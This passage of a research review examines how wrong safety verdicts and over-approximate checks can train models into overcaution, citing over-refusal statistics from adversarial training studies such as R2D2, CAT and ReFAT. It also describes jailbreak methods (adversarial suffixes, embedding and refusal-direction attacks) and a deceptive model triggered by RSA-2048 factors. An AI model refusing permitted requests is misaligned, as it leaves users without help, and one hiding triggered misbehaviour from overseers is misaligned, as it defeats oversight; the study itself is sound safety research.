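The classifier missed almost no harmful answers but flagged too many harmless ones. The two Qwen models rarely raised a false alarm but missed more than four fifths of the harmful answers. Gao did not tune the instructions, so better wording might have helped these models.

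The way the samples were selected could account for most of the gap between 90% accuracy and chance. Gao's figures imply that about 326 of the completions were harmless and that the HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 52 of them. Suppose another judge had flagged 65 of the 326, including all 52. The classifier would be right about only 13 of those 65, or 20%. On a sample split evenly between those harmless answers and harmful ones, of which it still caught 97%, its accuracy would be about 59%. This is close to what *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported, with no change to the classifier. The example assumes that the two judges make mistakes on the same answers, which is roughly what that paper found.

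The two studies also differ in other ways. HarmBench built its validation set to test this classifier, so the test favored it. The coin-flip study used newer models, whose answers may read differently from those the classifier was trained on. Its labels also counted hedged, partial compliance as harmful, whereas the HarmBench classifier is meant to flag only answers that substantially carry out the request. That difference would add misses, not false alarms, to the classifier's errors. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed.

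Gao's precision is the more relevant figure for a developer who trains on everything that one judge flags, but it comes from a set in which about 45% of the answers were harmful. If a model failed on 1% of requests and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, only about 6% of the reports would be correct. The true figure would probably be higher, because a safe model gives more plain refusals, which a good classifier should seldom flag. The coin-flip result matters more to a developer who wants a second judge to check the first one's flags, because it suggests that such a check could be nearly useless.

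A judge can also be strict about what it reports. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted an answer as a success only if it passed three separate tests. On 600 outputs, its judge flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. The team re-examined every disagreement between the judge and the human labels before calculating these rates, but did not re-examine the agreements, which may make the judge look slightly more accurate than it is.

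### What judges flag by mistake

The false alarms are often easy to recognise. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a request for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent. The model responded by warning parents to keep detergent away from children. Software that looks for standard refusal phrases found none and recorded a success. In another case, the request was for ways to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices without being noticed, and the model explained how to investigate a compromised wallet. A language model acting as judge recorded that as a success too.

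Davis and colleagues also tested three small language models on human-labelled responses from the SorryBENCH dataset, asking the same yes-or-no question of whether each response complied with the request. The table shows the share of responses each model misjudged.

| Type of answer, as labelled by people | Qwen 3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic refusal | 2.9% | 0% | 38.2% |
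| Refusal specific to the request | 0% | 1.0% | 22.5% |
| Refusal with a safe alternative | 2.9% | 0% | 23.5% |
| Substantive harmful answer | 73.5% | 82.4% | 30.4% |

Errors in the first three rows are false alarms, and errors in the last are misses. Given the same instructions, Gemma flagged more than a third of plain refusals, while the other two models flagged hardly any and missed most harmful answers. A developer who switched models could therefore change which kind of error dominates the training data. In a separate test of one attack, the reported success rate was 6% with Qwen as the judge and 88% with Gemma. Each judge also helped run the attack, so scoring alone may not explain the whole difference.

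*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on improving the safety of models that take spoken input, reports a similar pattern. People checked 500 verdicts by a language-model judge and found 43 false alarms and three misses. In all 43 false alarms, the answer began with a clear refusal and then gave related but harmless information, such as why the request was dangerous, how to prevent the harm or what legal alternatives there were. The paper attributes these errors to the judge reacting to the topic.

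Some flagged answers comply but contain nothing anyone could use. Gao credits *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) with showing that many attacks with high reported success rates produce answers that avoid refusing but have little real content. The StrongREJECT grader therefore scores how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether it refuses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Mei and colleagues (2024) and Yan and colleagues (2025), who found that a large share of supposed successes were hallucinated or practically useless, and that judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on real harmful knowledge.

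Whether an empty answer is a false alarm depends on the definition of harm. The coin-flip study would count an invented bomb recipe that could not work as harmful because the model tried to comply, while someone who cares only about what a reader could do with the recipe would call it harmless. Many cases are unclear even to people who have settled on a definition. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 answers and reconciled their disagreements, but 108 answers were still labelled ambiguous or partial. On the 132 clear ones, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%) and the classifier Llama Guard 102 times (77%). The sample deliberately included many answers on which automatic judges had disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers.

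### Harmful requests and harmless ones

Nearly all the requests in these examples were harmful, which limits what the audits can tell us about overcaution. If a judge wrongly flags the detergent warning and the developer replaces it with a refusal, the model learns to refuse a request that it should refuse anyway, but it may lose the useful part of the original answer. If training penalised the 43 answers in *SARSteer*, a model might learn to say that it can't help without giving the safety advice. That is a mild form of overcaution, and a test that only counts refusals would miss it because the model refuses both before and after training.

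The request in the Python example was harmless, but HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so audits based on it can't measure how often judges raise false alarms of that kind. A judge that flags 16% of harmless answers to harmful requests might flag a much smaller share of answers to ordinary questions, which contain less to set it off. But it might do badly on look-alike prompts, where the alarming words are in the request and the answer has to repeat them. To find out, someone would have to run the judge on answers to XSTest or a similar set and have people check its flags.

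Both kinds of audit also examine only the labels, so they can show that a developer's data contain mistakes, but not that a model trained on those data refuses more.

### What people who build red-teaming data do

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews describe habits in academia better than habits at the large developers.

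Several interviewees knew that a reported success might not be real. One remarked that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem", since a model asked how to build a bomb may give fictional instructions. Others struggled with answers that refused at first and then provided harmful material, or with rules that vary by place. A researcher working abroad was unsure whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from that at home. Another dropped 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with their labels.

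They used automated judges anyway, mostly because of scale. One had run a competition that produced more than two million interactions, too many for people to read. Another used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts, then kept those whose answers Llama Guard classed as harmful. Selecting prompts this way builds the classifier's mistakes into the dataset. If Llama Guard wrongly flags an answer, the prompt is kept as an example of a successful attack, and anyone who reuses the dataset inherits the error.

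One interviewee combined three evaluators (keyword matching, StrongREJECT and one of his own), expecting them to compensate for one another's inconsistencies. This works if the evaluators make different mistakes. The judges in the coin-flip study tended to make the same mistakes as one another, but none of them was a keyword matcher, so a mix of methods as different as the interviewee's might do better.

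Reuse can also multiply a mistake. An interviewee who worked with BeaverTails, a large public safety dataset, found that many of its harmful actions were rewordings of one another. If a labeller misunderstands an action that appears in twenty wordings, the dataset may contain twenty related errors, which is in theory the most damaging kind of clustering.

### Disagreement in stored training data

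BeaverTails gives an idea of how reliable stored safety labels are when people supply them instead of a machine judge. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BEAVERTAILS*, had the language model Alpaca-7B answer red-teaming questions, then had a team of more than 70 crowdworkers check the question-answer pairs for 14 kinds of harm. A pair counted as safe only if it had none of them. A dangerous question with a responsible answer could therefore be labeled safe, which avoids the crudest kind of false alarm, where a pair is marked unsafe just because the question is dangerous. The larger of the dataset's two versions has 333,963 labels for 99,734 distinct pairs, or a little over three labels per pair, and about 55% of the labels are "unsafe".

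The crowdworkers agreed on whether a pair was safe 81.68% of the time. If every pair has a correct label and each worker errs independently at a rate e, two workers agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e².

Setting this equal to 0.8168 gives an e of about 10%. On the same assumptions, a majority vote of three workers would be wrong about 3% of the time. The smaller version, with 30,207 pairs, had just one worker per pair, so no other workers could outvote a mistake, although a quality-control team re-evaluated the annotations.

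These estimates are rough. Two workers who share a misconception can agree and both be wrong, which would make the real error rate higher. Some disagreements are differences of opinion about what counts as harm, and counting those as errors would overstate the rate. Agreement figures also don't show how many of the errors were safe answers marked "unsafe" and how many were the reverse.

Workers also ranked the answers to each question by harmlessness, and they agreed only 60.91% of the time. If ties were rare, guessing would produce about 50% agreement. Workers had to rank every answer labelled safe above every answer labelled unsafe. So if a worker in the first stage wrongly labelled a good answer unsafe, it would have to rank below all the safe ones, including any that refused. Workers in the second stage could report labels that looked wrong, and the research team then corrected the comparisons.

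An error that nobody reported would stay in the rankings. Ji and colleagues used rankings of this kind to train a cost model, which estimates how harmful an answer is, and then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with it. A good answer mislabelled as harmful could therefore increase the penalty on similar good answers, even though no automated judge had flagged it.

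## Abstract models and failures that cannot happen

A person rereading a judge's flag can see that a warning about laundry detergent is harmless. For a failure found in an abstract model, like the collision at the level crossing, someone has to check whether the real system can produce it.

Most such reports come from verification, which means trying to prove that a system never breaks a given rule. For neural networks, exact verification is NP-complete even when the network and the rule are simple, and the difficulty grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verification software therefore often works with an abstract model of the network, also called an over-approximation. If this model never breaks the rule, the network doesn't either, but the model can break the rule even when the network never does.

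### A bound that is too loose

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. At most one of the two terms is positive at a time, so y is the distance of x from zero and never exceeds 1.

Software that bounds each term separately calculates that each lies between 0 and 1, then adds the upper limits to get an upper bound of 2 for y. If y must stay below 1.5, the software reports a possible violation in which both terms equal 1. No input produces this, because x would have to be both 1 and −1. The error occurs because the software doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x.

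The size of the error depends on how the network computes its sum. All three formulas below give the same y for every x between −1 and 1.

| Formula | Upper limit from separate bounds | True maximum |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 × ReLU(x) − x | 3 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) | 1 | 1 |

Two of these networks would trigger a false alarm and the third would pass, although they behave identically.

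### What training on the bound does

Suppose a robot steers back to its path at speed y = a × ReLU(x) + b × ReLU(−x), where x is how far it has strayed to the right or left, and a and b are adjustable weights. Suppose also that a = b = 1 fits the training data best. The true top speed is the larger of a and b, so both weights could rise almost to 1.5 without breaking the rule.

The separate bounds give a top speed of a + b. If training penalises a + b for exceeding 1.5, and the penalty is heavy enough, the weights will shrink until a + b = 1.5. The best fit to the data under that limit is a = b = 0.75. The robot then returns to its path at three quarters of the intended speed, although it would never have exceeded the limit.

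A lighter penalty does less damage. If the inputs are spread evenly and training minimises the average squared error plus a penalty of λ per unit of excess, both weights settle at 1 − 3λ until they reach 0.75, at λ = 1/12. More terms make the damage worse. If there are ten terms and only one can be active at a time, the bound is ten times the true maximum, and a heavy penalty would shrink each weight from 1 to 0.15.

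A network can also pass the check without shrinking its weights. The third formula in the table keeps the original behaviour and has an exact bound, so a network with an extra layer could use it and pass with no loss of speed. Training on an impossible failure does harm when the network lacks the capacity to implement such a formula, or when training does not find it.

### Replaying the failure on the real network

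A standard remedy in formal verification is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applied it to neural networks by merging neurons, which makes the network smaller and easier to check.

The method first splits each neuron into as many as four copies, so that raising any one copy's value either always raises the output or always lowers it. It then merges copies of the same kind within a layer and sets the new weights so that the merged network's output is never lower than the original's. Proving that the merged network's output stays at or below some limit therefore proves the same for the original.

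1. Search the merged network for an input that breaks the rule. If there is none, the original network is safe and the search ends.
2. If there is one, run the original network on that input.
3. If the original also breaks the rule, the failure is real and the search ends.
4. If it does not, the counterexample is spurious. Split one or more merged neurons to make the model more exact, and go back to step 1.

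In the paper's illustration, the original network outputs 3 for some input and the merged network outputs 5. If the limit is 10, the difference doesn't matter because both outputs are below it. If the limit is 4, the merged network produces a spurious counterexample, and a split that lowered its output to 3.5 would remove that counterexample. The procedure always ends, provided each search does, because enough splits restore the original network.

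The spurious counterexample also helps locate the fault in the model. In another small example, three neurons with values of 1, 4 and 2 were merged into one with a value of 4. The software scores each neuron by how much the merger changed its value and incoming weights, then splits off the neuron with the highest score, which here is the one whose value should have been 1. For the robot, a suitable refinement would be to check negative and positive values of x separately. One term is zero in each half, so both bounds are 1 and the alarm disappears.

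Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. On 90 queries with a limit of 20 hours each, an existing verifier settled 35 by itself and 58 with the merging procedure. On 900 queries about small changes to the input, the verifier settled 893 by itself and 805 with merging, but merging was usually much faster when it worked.

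The size of the final networks suggests how common spurious counterexamples were. In the 90-query test, the search began with at most 24 merged neurons, four in each of six hidden layers. By the time a query was settled, the network had grown to an average of 385 nodes, including about ten inputs and outputs. Growing that much takes around 350 splits. The software splits neurons only after a spurious counterexample, although one counterexample can lead to several splits. Since a real failure ends the search, every counterexample in a run except possibly the last is spurious. A developer who saved them all for training, without step 2, would have a dataset made up largely of failures that cannot happen.

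Step 2 also takes the least compute, because it needs only one run of the network. A developer who wants training data rather than a proof could keep only the counterexamples that pass this step.

Training on spurious violations of a rule discourages a system from doing what the rule forbids, which makes it overcautious only if the rule forbids something risky. One ACAS Xu rule, for example, requires the networks to advise "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far away, so a violation is an unnecessary turn. Training on spurious violations of this rule would discourage turning, and if the effect spread to closer encounters, the aircraft might turn too rarely.

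*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) extended the idea to the kind of network used for images. The method simplifies a network by cutting connections. A neuron that has lost its incoming connections becomes a free input, which may take any value within limits computed beforehand. In the paper's example, two internal values are always equal and cancel out, so the output is always 0. Cutting the link between them lets the simplified network output 2. The simplified network can still be used to prove that the original output never reaches 5, but it produces a spurious counterexample to the claim that the original output stays below 1. The software replays a counterexample by discarding the values of the added inputs and running the original network on the rest. It refines the model by restoring some of the connections.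 The method reduced the verifier's running time by 15.7% on average.

Replaying a failure is harder when there is no exact version of the system to run. For example, some software repairs a reinforcement-learning agent using a safety critic, which is a model that predicts danger. Unless someone tries an action, the software has only the critic's estimate of how dangerous it is.

### Training on counterexamples without a replay

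*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) presents a method for training networks that must obey a rule of the form "if the input satisfies Q, the output must satisfy R", such as never giving two incompatible labels to the same item. The method uses counterexamples from an over-approximation directly in training.

The last layer of such a network turns a list of internal values into the output. SMLE clips each internal value to a range. To check the rule, the software considers every combination of values within those ranges, whether or not the earlier layers can produce it. After each ordinary training step, it searches for a combination that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it makes the smallest change to the last layer's weights that fixes this counterexample and the others it has stored. After ordinary training ends, it repeats the search and repair until it finds no more counterexamples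 or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. If none remain, the network is certain to obey the rule.

Francobaldi and Lombardi say that a counterexample of this kind is inconclusive, but the training still changes the model in response to it. In the robot example, with both terms clipped between 0 and 1 and no constant added to the output, the smallest repair to a = b = 1 is again a = b = 0.75.

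The search also prioritizes strong counterexamples, those that need the largest repair. For the robot, the strongest counterexample has both terms equal to 1, which is impossible. In every combination that can occur, at least one term is zero and the rule holds. Prioritizing strong counterexamples makes training faster, but it can also steer the search towards where the simplified model exaggerates most. Picking the attack with the highest score from the judge has the same effect.

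In tests on synthetic and real data, SMLE was slightly less accurate than a baseline that corrected the training data beforehand and the predictions afterwards. Impossible counterexamples may account for some of the gap, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to tell how much. A more informative comparison would train the same network twice, once on every counterexample and once on only those that a replay confirmed.

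However, the second network would have no guarantee. To prove that a network obeys a rule, a developer must eliminate every counterexample in the abstract model, either by refining the model or by changing the network. SMLE changes the network because exact checking is too slow for large networks. A developer may therefore knowingly accept some of the lost accuracy to get a proof. Training a chatbot on a judge's false alarms doesn't produce a proof.

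### Certified training

Certified training is the best-developed use of this idea. Researchers mostly apply it to image classifiers, where the rule is that small changes to the pixels must not change the label. The simplest form, interval bound propagation, passes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer, much as in the robot example, and trains the network on the worst output those limits allow. Researchers then report standard accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network labels correctly, and certified accuracy, the share for which a verifier can also prove that no permitted change would alter the correct label.

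Networks trained this way usually lose some standard accuracy, but impossible failures are only one reason. Keeping the same label under every small change is demanding in itself, so a network trained only on real failures also loses some accuracy. To isolate the effect of the impossible failures, one could train two networks on the same images with the same permitted changes, one using the worst real inputs a search can find and the other using the bounds, and compare their standard accuracy. The comparison would be imperfect because a search misses some real failures that the bounds cover.

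Newer methods reduce the looseness. Some compute bounds only for a small box of inputs around a bad case that a search has found, and others mix the loss from the bounds with the loss on real inputs. A small box helps in the robot example because the second term is always zero for x between 0.8 and 1, so the separate bounds give exactly 1. However, training on small boxes no longer covers the whole permitted range, which leaves more for the verifier to prove afterwards.

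Impossible failures are only part of the problem. Networks trained on plain intervals have often reached higher certified accuracy than networks trained on tighter bounds, which allow fewer such failures. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds can make the training loss more erratic and so harder to reduce in small steps. The robot example shows a mild version of this. A penalty on the loose bound, a + b, lowers both weights smoothly, while a penalty on the exact maximum lowers only the larger weight, and which one is larger can change from one step to the next.

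The harm that false alarms do may therefore not depend only on how many there are. A developer who made an abstract model more exact would get fewer reports of failures that cannot happen, but could still end up with a worse network because training became harder. The result is less relevant to replay, which removes individual reports without changing how the software computes the loss.

### Real counterexamples that are not mistakes

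Some counterexamples are false alarms even though a replay reproduces them. The usual test of an image classifier allows small changes to a picture's pixels and reports a failure if any allowed change alters the label. But if a handwritten 0 already looks a little like a 6, a small change can make it look much more like one. If the classifier then answers 6, the test reports a failure, although a person would say the new answer is right.

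Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often this happens. They ran a leading verifier on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). They used a panel of other classifiers in place of a human expert, with nine for digits and thirteen for photographs. They counted a label for the altered image as reasonable if about 30% of the panel chose it, and a counterexample as a false alarm if the network's new answer was one of the reasonable labels.

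The paper reports false-alarm rates of 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs. These match its counts for one network on each dataset (48 of 695 counterexamples for digits and 12 of 615 for photographs). Pooling the counts for all its networks gives 5.7% and 3.4%.

The researchers then checked the panel's verdicts by hand for those two networks, and found more false alarms than the panel had.

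| Dataset | Counterexamples | False alarms according to the panel | False alarms found by hand | Of these, caught by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) | 35 |
| Photographs | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) | 8 |

The paper gives the hand-checked rate for digits as 12.86%, but its counts come to 11.4%. With either figure, the panel missed more than half of the false alarms on digits and more than three quarters on photographs. It also wrongly dismissed 13 real failures on digits and four on photographs. A developer who used such a panel to clean training data would leave most of the false alarms in place.

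Afzal and colleagues had more success when they used the panel to list the reasonable labels for the original picture, then limited the verifier's search to changes that led to a label outside that list. On the same digit network, the false-alarm rate fell to 3.2%, or 22 of 682. The number of pictures for which the verifier could prove that no failure existed rose only from 294 to 307, evidently because most pictures that had produced a false alarm also had a real failure nearby.

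No one retrained the networks on these reports, so their effect on behaviour can only be inferred. A network trained to answer 0 for a picture that now looks like a 6 would learn to ignore the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 0. It would become less sensitive, which is overcaution only in a loose sense. A language model might make a similar mistake if it learned to treat "kill a Python process" the same as "kill a person" because the wording is similar.

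### Describing a failure instead of producing one

Some researchers have proposed deliberately training advanced AI on abstract failures. Adversarial training penalises only the failures that a search can produce, and a capable model might misbehave only in situations that no one can stage in advance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a public factoring challenge. A red-teamer who cannot factor the number cannot trigger the behaviour in training, but someone may publish the factors after the model is in use.

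Christiano suggests letting the adversary describe such a situation without producing it. He calls the description a pseudo-input, and an example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer, probably a person working with copies of the model, judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in the situation described, and training penalises the model if so. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops the idea in detail and quotes two conditions that Christiano sets for it. First, it must still be easy enough for the model to avoid behaving unacceptably on every pseudo-input. Second, if the model does behave unacceptably on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily.

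The conditions conflict, much as they do with an over-approximation, because allowing more descriptions makes the adversary's task easier and the model's harder. Adversarial training in a language model's embedding space has a similar tradeoff, since it changes the numbers that represent words, possibly to values that no text could produce.

The first condition matters most for overcaution. Christiano would exclude a description such as "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". That description assumes the failure it is meant to test for, so even a safe model could not pass.

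The same problem arises in less obvious cases than that of the driving controller blamed for a pedestrian it could not avoid. Suppose an assistant that fills orders for a hospital pharmacy is tested on the description "an order that looks correct in every way the assistant can check, but will poison the patient". Any assistant that fills orders would fill this one and be penalized. Better judgement can't help, because the description rules out any sign of trouble. The assistant can avoid the penalty only by filling no orders or sending every one to a person.

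Under Hubinger's definition of acceptable behaviour, a passive model always passes, because failing to do anything interesting counts as acceptable. An honest mistake is acceptable too, which would excuse the pharmacy assistant if the overseer applied the definition correctly. The plan also calls for high average reward, which works against passivity, but the reward has to outweigh the penalties for failures that the model cannot avoid.

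### Weighting descriptions by how likely they are

Hubinger's main reply is to weigh each description by its chance of coming true. In place of a strict list of permitted pseudo-inputs, he approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in use as the largest value, over all descriptions α, of

P(α) × P(unacceptable behaviour, given α).

A situation with a one-in-a-billion chance of arising adds at most 10⁻⁹ to the overall failure rate, even if the model is certain to fail in it. A situation that arises once in a thousand inputs, and in which the model fails 1% of the time, adds 10⁻⁵, which is ten thousand times as much. An impossible situation adds nothing, so if the probabilities are right, weighting situations by probability removes the incentive to guard against failures that cannot happen.

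The probabilities are estimates, though, and because the adversary looks for the description with the highest product, it will tend to find those whose likelihood the overseer has overestimated. A commenter on Hubinger's post raised the further difficulty that the likelihood of a situation may depend on whether the adversary proposed it, since training changes the model and the deployed model changes the world it operates in.

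False alarms can also arise because the overseer is suspicious by default. In Hubinger's scheme, it should start out highly uncertain, and accept that a model is safe in some situation only if it understands the model well enough that it would have noticed a problem. This protects against deceptive models, but it also means that a safe model whose workings nobody understands will keep being penalised whenever the adversary names a moderately plausible failure that the overseer can't rule out.

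Hubinger considers this the most demanding part of the plan. A model must exist that is competitive, safe and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm that it is safe, and training must be able to find it. He thinks the approach has little chance if no method of making models transparent achieves this. The three formulas for the robot's speed show the difficulty on a small scale. All three are safe, but only the third is written so that a simple check can confirm it. If a large model has no equivalent of the third formula, or training can't find it, the model can satisfy the overseer only by doing less.

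Another commenter worried about the opposite error, that training against the overseer's verdicts would produce a model that only looks acceptable. Hubinger replied that the check needs to work only before a model becomes deceptive, so he expects this to be an ordinary, solvable overfitting problem.

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, develops the probabilistic version further. The centre wants to estimate how often a model would trigger a "catastrophe detector", even when failures are too rare to find by testing. The paper describes its methods as instances of the relaxation that Hubinger's plan requires.

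In one illustration, a detector fires only when an action scores too high in 20 directions at once. If each high score is caused by a different feature that is active 1% of the time, and the features are independent, the chance of all 20 occurring together is 10⁻⁴⁰. Independence is a strong assumption. The chance would be much higher if the features tended to appear together, and zero if they excluded one another.

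In the robot example, suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Treating the two terms as independent gives a 3.1% chance that y exceeds 1.5, although the true chance is zero. The centre's simplest method models each layer with a bell curve that includes how the values vary together. A bell curve with the correct averages and covariances for the two terms gives a chance of about 0.03%. The false alarm remains, but it would carry about a hundredth as much weight in training.

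The Alignment Research Center's plan also assumes, much like Christiano's first condition, that a model can be useful while almost never triggering the detector. If ordinary engineering advice triggered the detector, training would push the model to withhold that advice, however well the centre estimated the probabilities. The centre says it does not yet know how to build a detector that meets this requirement and still has a reasonable chance of catching real catastrophes.

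Rough estimates might still distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one, because the centre expects a deceptive model to cause catastrophes far more often. An overestimate that affected both models equally would do little harm in that comparison, but in training it would penalise the harmless model too. In the centre's experiments so far, its methods had not done better than importance sampling, which tests unusual inputs more often than they would normally occur and adjusts the estimate to compensate. Importance sampling can miss rare failures, but because it runs the model on real inputs, it cannot report behaviour that the model is incapable of.

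## Adversarial training experiments on language models

Researchers have also trained language models on failures that no user could cause. Several teams then counted how many harmless requests the models refused. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison between attacks that users could carry out and attacks that they could not.

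R2D2, an earlier method from the HarmBench paper, attacks a model with real text. Software adds a string of characters to a harmful request and keeps altering the string to make a harmful answer more likely. It may look like gibberish, but a user could type it. CAT and CAPO, the methods from Xhonneux and colleagues, instead slightly shift the embeddings, the numbers that represent words inside the model, to make the harmful answer more likely. Like a pseudo-input, the result need not match any text that a user could type. Attacking embeddings is appealing because it takes much less computation, with R2D2 needing about 300 times as much as CAPO.

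In all three methods the attacked request is harmful, so refusing it is correct. Any false alarms here are therefore mostly impossible inputs with correct labels, rather than harmless requests that a judge wrongly flagged.

### Three terms in the loss

R2D2 and CAT both minimise a sum of roughly this form:

−log p(refusal | attacked request) + log p(harmful answer | attacked request) − log p(useful answer | ordinary request).

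The first term moves the model towards a refusal, which in CAT is always "Sorry, I can't do that". The second moves it away from the harmful answer, and the third is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations. Without the third term, a model could do very well by refusing everything, because every request in the other two terms is harmful. R2D2 turned out to need the third term for this reason. In both methods, seven of every eight training examples are ordinary conversations.

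The second term of the loss can also make a model overcautious by itself, without any mistaken report. The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by making an already unlikely answer even less likely. In early experiments, Xhonneux and colleagues found that models which went too far in this direction stopped answering harmless requests. They added cut-offs to CAT so that lowering the probability past a certain point barely reduces the loss.

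CAPO uses no ordinary conversations and relies on a comparison with the original model. Let h be the change in the log-probability of the refusal minus the change in the log-probability of the harmful answer, with the new model under attack and the original not. CAPO minimises

(h − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest when h is 2, meaning the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer have risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Raising the odds further increases the loss, so training does not keep pushing the model toward refusal.

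### Forty harmless commands

HarmBench's harmful requests are mostly commands that begin with phrases such as "Tell me" or "Give instructions". Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests with the same grammar, including "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake" and "Tell me how to kill a linux process", and checked the answers by hand. The table shows the number of refusals, calculated from the paper's percentages.

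| Model | Before adversarial training | CAT | CAPO | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 14 | 4 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| Zephyr-7B | 0 | 0 or 1 | – | 23 |

The entry for Zephyr with CAT is uncertain because the paper reports that the model answered 99% of the 40 requests, which would be 39.6 requests.

The model trained on real text refused more than half of these requests, while a closely related model trained on perturbed embeddings refused almost none. This shows that over-refusal can occur even when the training attacks are possible, and that training on impossible attacks is not enough to cause it. The Phi-3 results support this conclusion. CAT and CAPO both attack embeddings, but CAT produced more than three times as many refusals, so the difference must be due to the loss function or the other training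 settings.

Xhonneux and colleagues say R2D2 refused harmless requests because it had overfit to the grammar of the harmful ones in its training data. The model refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely. Polite wording also got it to answer a harmful request that it had refused as a command. It had apparently learned to treat commands as a sign of danger. If so, one-sided training data made the model overcautious even though every label was correct.

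Earlier tests had missed the problem because researchers used a chat template when they tested safety but not when they measured usefulness with standard knowledge tests such as MMLU. A chat template is a fixed set of markers around each message that separates the user's words from the model's. A model can refuse most requests in chat and still do well on a test run without the template. R2D2 scored 61.7 on MMLU, slightly above the original Zephyr's 60.3.

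When the team gave the models 5,700 MMLU questions with the template on, none of the original models refused any. R2D2 refused 308 (5.4%), Zephyr with CAT refused 217 (3.8%), and no other model refused more than 20. The gap between R2D2 and CAT, which trains on unreal attacks, is much smaller here than on the 40 commands. Those commands were designed to match the grammar of the harmful set, so they exaggerate how much more cautious R2D2 was than CAT in general.

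The two Zephyr models differ in more than their attacks. R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral-7B, while CAT started from the finished Zephyr chat model. CAT also had cut-offs in its loss and trained only a small set of added parameters. Any of these differences could have affected refusals.

### Attacks inside the network

Latent adversarial training moves the attack to a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained four models with different methods, all starting from Llama-2-7B, so one of the differences in the Zephyr comparison is gone. They then sent the trained models harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of the harmful ones.

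| Training | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 97.6% |
| Refusal training without attacks | 93.6% |
| R2D2 | 93.8% |
| Embedding attacks | 94.4% |
| Embedding and latent attacks | 96.2% |

The standard errors for the trained models are between 1.6 and 3.5 points, which is too large to rank them. The experiment gives no sign that training against either kind of attack added to the overcaution that plain refusal training caused. R2D2 did no worse than the rest here, which suggests that the 23 refusals in the Zephyr test depended on the starting model or on details of the training.

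Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, used an internal attack that takes less compute, in a method called ReFAT. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and treated the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents harm. During training they removed this direction from the activations for harmful requests and trained the model to refuse anyway. Several real attacks changed the activations in much the same way, so the removal imitates an effect that text can produce.

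The team measured compliance on 100 safe prompts from XSTest.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| Refusal training without attacks | 96.4% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| R2D2 | 90.2% | 80.0% | – |
| CAT | 96.6% | 83.6% | 87.9% |
| Latent adversarial training | 98.0% | – | – |
| ReFAT | 97.6% | 88.4% | 88.7% |

R2D2, the only method in the table that searches for real text, has the lowest compliance on both models trained with it. Comparing ReFAT with refusal training without attacks is more informative, because the two used the same data and differed only in whether training removed the harm signal. ReFAT models answered at least as many harmless prompts and were usually harder to attack. On Mistral, one common attack succeeded 21.8% of the time after ReFAT and 43.4% after plain refusal training.

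However, the training data for both included 150 other examples from XSTest. Training on prompts so similar to the test could have masked overcaution that would appear on other kinds of prompts.

### Newer comparisons

*MixAT* (2025) makes it harder to dismiss the unreality of training examples as a cause of overcaution. It trained some models on real text, made by having another language model rewrite harmful requests as persuasive prose. It trained others with the MixAT method, which perturbs the embeddings of the same kind of text. The table shows the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that each model answered.

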